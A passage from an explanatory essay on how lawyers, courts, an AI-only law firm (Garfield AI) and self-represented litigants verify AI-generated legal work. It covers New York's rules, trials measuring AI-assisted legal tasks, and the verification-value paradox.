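| Opens every source | 81 of 90 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 89 | 2 |

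The reviewer who opens every source leaves the fewest errors but also makes the fewest correct decisions, fewer even than the reviewer who doesn't read the brief. As a result, somebody needlessly rewrites or researches again nine good statements. Most lawyers should gladly accept that extra work for a brief, but they might reasonably prefer to skim a rough summary of old emails.

A better tool makes careful review less rewarding. If only 2 of the 100 statements were wrong, the careful reviewer with the same two rates would reject about ten correct statements and catch one or two wrong ones. After a few such briefs, many people would start to skim.

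An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences in how many wrong answers reviewers catch. In the Australian experiment with articles on threatened animals, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. But the published averages imply that people who read an AI's explanation accepted about 98% of the right answers and caught only about 40% of the wrong ones, while people who saw three paragraphs of the article accepted about 84% and caught about 80%.

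### Williams's objection

In July 2026 Williams published a critique of New York's rules, guidelines and training materials on AI. A lawyer deciding how far to rely on a tool needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how likely somebody is to catch them. Williams finds that studies of legal AI have measured only how often tools fail, and only for a few tools at particular times.

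The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks of AI tools aren't available, yet it tells lawyers in its guidelines to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". Legal aid organizations, which represent people who can't afford a lawyer, are advised to establish the tools' error rates themselves. In 2024 a judge in Saratoga County improvised experiments to test an AI tool's reliability while deciding a case.

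Williams argues that in place of evidence the institutions rely on procedures, each of which leaves an important question open:

| Procedure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A written policy to verify AI output | How much checking this tool needs for this task |
| Training | What the error rates are, since the trainers don't know them either |
| A small private test | Whether the result holds for other tasks, other users or the next version |
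| Advice from a specialist | What evidence the specialist has |
| Approval by the courts' technology division | Whether an approved tool is suitable for a particular task |
| A signature | Whether the review caught anything |

Williams thinks the lawyer in *Withers* whose firm had a verification policy illustrates the problem, because the policy did not specify how much verification the tool needed. That reading is generous to the lawyer, who had not checked at all. Knowing the tool's error rate would have helped only if she had acted on it.

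Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build shared benchmarks, keep them up to date, and give firms software to test AI tools on their own confidential files. The proposal is modeled on document review in large lawsuits, where researchers worked out how to measure the software's error rates and courts have accepted the method for over a decade.

The objection applies most strongly to Opinion 512, which lets lawyers check less after testing a tool, and to the model rule's requirement that they understand a tool's limitations. Lawyers need error rates to decide what they can safely skip, but not to look up 60 citations and confirm that the cases exist, which is most of what the model rule's certificate requires.

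### Why have a rule before the evidence exists?

The courts could not reasonably wait for the benchmarks, because lawyers were already citing invented cases in their filings and a benchmark of one year's tools would be partly out of date by the next. A rule that makes the signer responsible applies to any tool, including ones that nobody has tested.

A rule about the finished paper also means judges don't have to investigate how an error arose. In the Chicago lead-paint case, the law firm blamed AI for only two invented cases among many misstatements. Under such a rule, the signer is responsible for all the invented material, whoever or whatever produced it. New York's decision not to require disclosure fits this approach.

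Such a rule lets the lawyer who knows the case decide how to check. Williams notes that when checking takes a lot of work, a lawyer may turn down the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for the parts that are easy to verify. The lawyer may also verify everything anyway, or verify what is practical and accept the remaining risk. The best choice depends on the client and on how much the point matters, which no court rule could specify in advance.

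Penalties can also make checking worth the effort. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) treats law as a field where people still verify AI output because failing to check is worse for them than the work of checking. Its evidence is that courts have imposed sanctions and ordered lawyers to certify their use of AI, but this doesn't show how many lawyers check. The fines so far are also often too small to outweigh the work of checking.

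There is a good case for the rules as a way to decide who bears the loss, but it gives no reason to believe that a careful reviewer catches most errors.

### What the trials measured

The trial with the most detailed results on law students is *AI-Powered Lawyering*, led by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The March 2025 version had 127 participants, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). They completed six typical junior-lawyer tasks, such as writing a client email, writing a legal memo and analyzing a complaint.

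Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that retrieves documents before answering, and o1-preview was an early "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering. The researchers randomly assigned the tools to tasks and students, then graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025).

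Students who used AI did better work on four of the six tasks. Their productivity rose by 34% to 140%, but the effect on accuracy was mixed, according to Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?*. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while work done with o1-preview contained more, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026).

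The counts of hallucinations left in the finished work come closest to measuring how well the students checked, but they also depend on how many hallucinations the tool produced. If a tool produces ten and the student catches eight, two remain, the same number as if the tool produces two and the student catches none. Vincent's good result may therefore be due to Vincent producing few hallucinations rather than to students catching them. The trial's registration, Barry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), lists productivity and work quality as the outcomes, so the researchers did not set out to measure detection.

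Earlier trials also concentrated on speed and quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some law students GPT-4 and graded all the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students work on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. That fits the Stanford finding that people check a source's own words faster than a paraphrase.

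*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which summarizes the Nielsen trial, also reports its own randomized trial. A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but someone has to check whether the plaintiff is entitled to it. In the trial, people reviewed debt-collection cases with a custom AI system that showed highlights and citations. Speed and accuracy both improved significantly, which the researchers say may be a first for a legal task. Review accuracy is closer to a measure of error detection than a grade for writing quality is, but the participants were using AI to judge debt cases, not looking for mistakes in a brief written by AI.

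In an experiment by Schwarcz, students who used AI early in a series of legal tasks did better later, even without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. The result, which surprised the researchers, is relevant to whether AI weakens the skills that reviewers need. The researchers also point to risks when people use AI to revise legal analysis.

### A tool for checking deposition summaries

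Omissions are the errors reviewers are least likely to notice, and software might help catch them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for checking summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of witnesses answering questions under oath before trial. The nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines.

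A language model first lists the transcript's key facts, each with page and line numbers. The system then scores each fact by whether the summary contains it fully (2), partly (1) or not at all (0), and shows the reviewer what is missing. It also checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary gave a life insurance policy's value as $10 million. The cited lines included the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the system marked the citation as insufficient.

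Software redoes part of the work that a lawyer would otherwise redo to find omissions, which could be a practical compromise. But the list of facts also comes from a language model, so the tool would not reveal a fact missing from both the list and the summary. A reviewer who trusts the list might also read less of the transcript. Farzi and colleagues report no trial with users, so the paper doesn't show that lawyers catch more errors or work faster with the tool.

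### Do people miss more errors when an AI wrote the draft?

A direct test would give two groups of lawyers the same draft with the same planted errors, and tell one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that an AI did. The test should also include drafts that people and AI really wrote, because fluent AI prose may hide mistakes even from a suspicious reader. The trials with law students did something else, as did the best experiments on detection:

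| Study | Participants | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 59 law students | Speed and quality |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 206 law students | Speed and quality |
| *AI-Powered Lawyering* | 127 law students | Productivity, quality and hallucinations left in the work |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | People reviewing debt cases | Speed and accuracy of the review |
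| Farzi and colleagues | None | No measurements of reviewers |
| Australian experiment on threatened animals | 162 members of the public | Speed and detection of wrong answers |
| *HoT* | Users checking AI reasoning | Speed and detection of wrong answers |

In experiments that measured detection, people caught only about 40% of wrong answers after reading an AI's explanation, and about 55% with the highlighting in *HoT*. The participants were not lawyers checking legal work, and lawyers might do better on their own subject.

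In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), US public defenders said that misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to spot than obvious citation errors. One described an answer from the AI in Westlaw or Lexis about whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the lawyer read the case and found that it didn't support the answer.

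Encountering errors may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The survey relies on self-reports, and students who check more often may not catch more errors. The paper also reports that AI models made confident errors about a 2018 change to an Indian statute. A student who watches for invented cases could easily accept an answer based on the old version of a real law.

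### The verification-value paradox

Careful checking also takes time, perhaps as much as the AI saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more its output needs to be checked by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj argues that lawyers can't skip the checks because AI models generate text without establishing whether it is true, and because users can't see how the models arrived at it.

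In a newspaper commentary, Yuvaraj (2025), *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, the paradox is a hypothesis. The mechanism is that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients, and the more important verification becomes. Put simply:

net saving = time saved in producing the draft − extra time spent checking it

Say a lawyer needs five hours to research and write a memo that cites 15 cases. An AI can produce a draft almost immediately, and the lawyer then has to decide how much to check. The minutes below are invented:

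| Step | Without AI | AI, and the lawyer reads the cited cases | AI, and the lawyer also repeats the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the cases | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Reading 15 cases, 10 minutes each | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Writing, or prompting and editing | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 180 | 270 |

A lawyer who reads every case cited in the draft still saves two hours. Repeating the search to make sure that the draft omits nothing important takes 90 minutes of that. If the draft also cites two invented cases and the lawyer spends 15 minutes looking for each, that takes up the remaining 30 minutes.

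Reading the 15 cases doesn't reduce the time the AI saves, because the lawyer would have read them anyway. The saving depends mostly on how far the lawyer trusts the AI's search. A lawyer who knows the field may notice a missing case without repeating the search, and so still save most of the two hours. A lawyer who doesn't know the field saves little time if they check properly. A lawyer who reads nothing avoids four and a half hours of work, which helps explain why some lawyers skip the reading.

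In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner replies that there is no paradox, because lawyers have always had to verify the work of juniors and experts. Editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch, and Yuvaraj offers no data on how long verification takes. The practitioner adds that many litigators didn't read their cases even before AI.

The point about data is fair. The claim about litigators, if true, makes AI look worse, since a lawyer who copies citations from an old brief usually copies real cases. A commenter on the article similarly argues that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which isn't a problem with textbooks. The commenter adds that lawyers have to check what the AI leaves out as much as what it says.

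The practitioner also objects that Yuvaraj relies on old studies of hallucinations. Yuvaraj's commentary does cite error rates of 17% to 33% from the Stanford tests of spring 2024. Better tools would reduce the time wasted on invented cases, but a lawyer can cut checking time only with some evidence that the tool has improved at the task in question. Williams's missing error rates would be worth money because they could provide that evidence.

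According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj's paper concludes that automated checks don't solve the problem because they may share AI's flaws. A second language model may share them, but an ordinary program that searches a judgment for a quotation doesn't. Such a program can take over some of the dullest checking at almost no cost.

The productivity gains in *AI-Powered Lawyering* also count against the claim that checking always cancels the benefit. But the students were not signing court papers and had less reason to check than a practicing lawyer. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) distinguishes between low-stakes tasks, where verification takes little effort, and core legal work, where it takes a lot. That seems about right, and it means the paradox applies to research for a brief but not to much of lawyers' other work.

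### Garfield AI

Garfield AI, a law firm in England, tries to make checking its AI's work affordable by limiting what the AI may do. The firm helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. In May 2025 it became the first purely AI-based firm licensed by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales.

A user uploads an unpaid invoice and the contract, if there is one. The system checks for problems, such as a claim that is too old, and drafts a letter. If the debtor doesn't pay, the system can prepare the claim and the documents for trial. A polite reminder costs £2 and a formal letter before legal action £7.50, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

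The client must approve every step, which helps catch factual errors because the client knows what the debtor ordered and paid. Approval does little to catch legal errors, since a client who is a plumber, for example, can't be expected to know whether a letter meets the court's procedural rules. The SRA therefore also required processes for checking the quality of the work, and the system can't propose case law. This restriction removes the risk of invented cases, which led to most of the sanctions in New York, but it also limits the firm to disputes that rarely need case law.

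Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, though the SRA's announcement doesn't identify them. The firm must also carry insurance, so a client who loses money because of a mistake can claim compensation.

At the launch, co-founder Philip Young, an experienced commercial litigator, was checking every document the system generated. Young told Legal Futures that he would move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in their quality, but the article gives no error rate or date for the change. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) describes Young as still reviewing AI-generated content and handling unusual cases in July 2026, but does not specify whether he reads everything.

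If the firm grows, its prices will make it hard to avoid checking only a sample of documents. At £200 an hour, £7.50 pays for just over two minutes of a solicitor's time. Checking every document may still be possible at the current scale, because users started a little over 600 claims in about a year, or roughly a dozen a week. It would not be possible with thousands of claims a week, and reviewers could then catch a faulty document only if it was in the sample.

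In 2026 Garfield won its first trial. Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026) reports that Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees and paid Garfield about £400. It also reports that no lawyer handled the work before the trial, which is hard to reconcile with Young's review of the documents, unless reviewing doesn't count as handling. The system drafted four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* explains that the case depended on whether the parties had made an oral agreement and on what terms. The client could check statements about the agreement better than any solicitor could. The win shows that the documents were good enough for this trial, but not how often the system makes mistakes.

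### People without a lawyer

New York's model rule applies to every "attorney or party", so people who represent themselves must understand the AI tool, review the court paper and certify it just as a lawyer does, and they can face sanctions too. Williams objects that this burdens the people least able to meet the requirements. Low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so many of them would realistically get no advice without a chatbot.

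Litigants are using AI more and more. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints that Williams cites, the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, but an increase that large is probably real. AI can make an incoherent complaint readable, which helps both the judge and the litigant, but it can also make a hopeless argument look respectable.

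Accounts on Reddit suggest that few people check much. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyzed 153 accounts of using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared the answers of several AI models, and some asked other Reddit users before acting. Most accounts did not mention any checking. Some people may have checked without writing about it, so the share who checked is probably higher than the accounts indicate. But the researchers found that people often acted because the advice sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them, and neither is evidence that it was right.

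Comparing several models is better than nothing, but when they disagree, a layperson can't easily tell which legal authority settles the question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people are especially likely to believe a wrong answer when it matches what they already thought. Benchmarks don't capture this because they are mostly built on the assumption that a lawyer will supply the facts and review the answer.

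A litigant can still do part of what the model rule requires. Searching a free database for each cited case takes a few minutes, and a case that doesn't turn up should stay out of the filing until a librarian or court help desk has found it. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument is much harder, and finding a case that the AI left out may be impossible without legal training. Taquidir had solicitors who took responsibility for her documents for about £400, while a New Yorker who drafts the same claim with a chatbot signs it without anyone sharing that responsibility.
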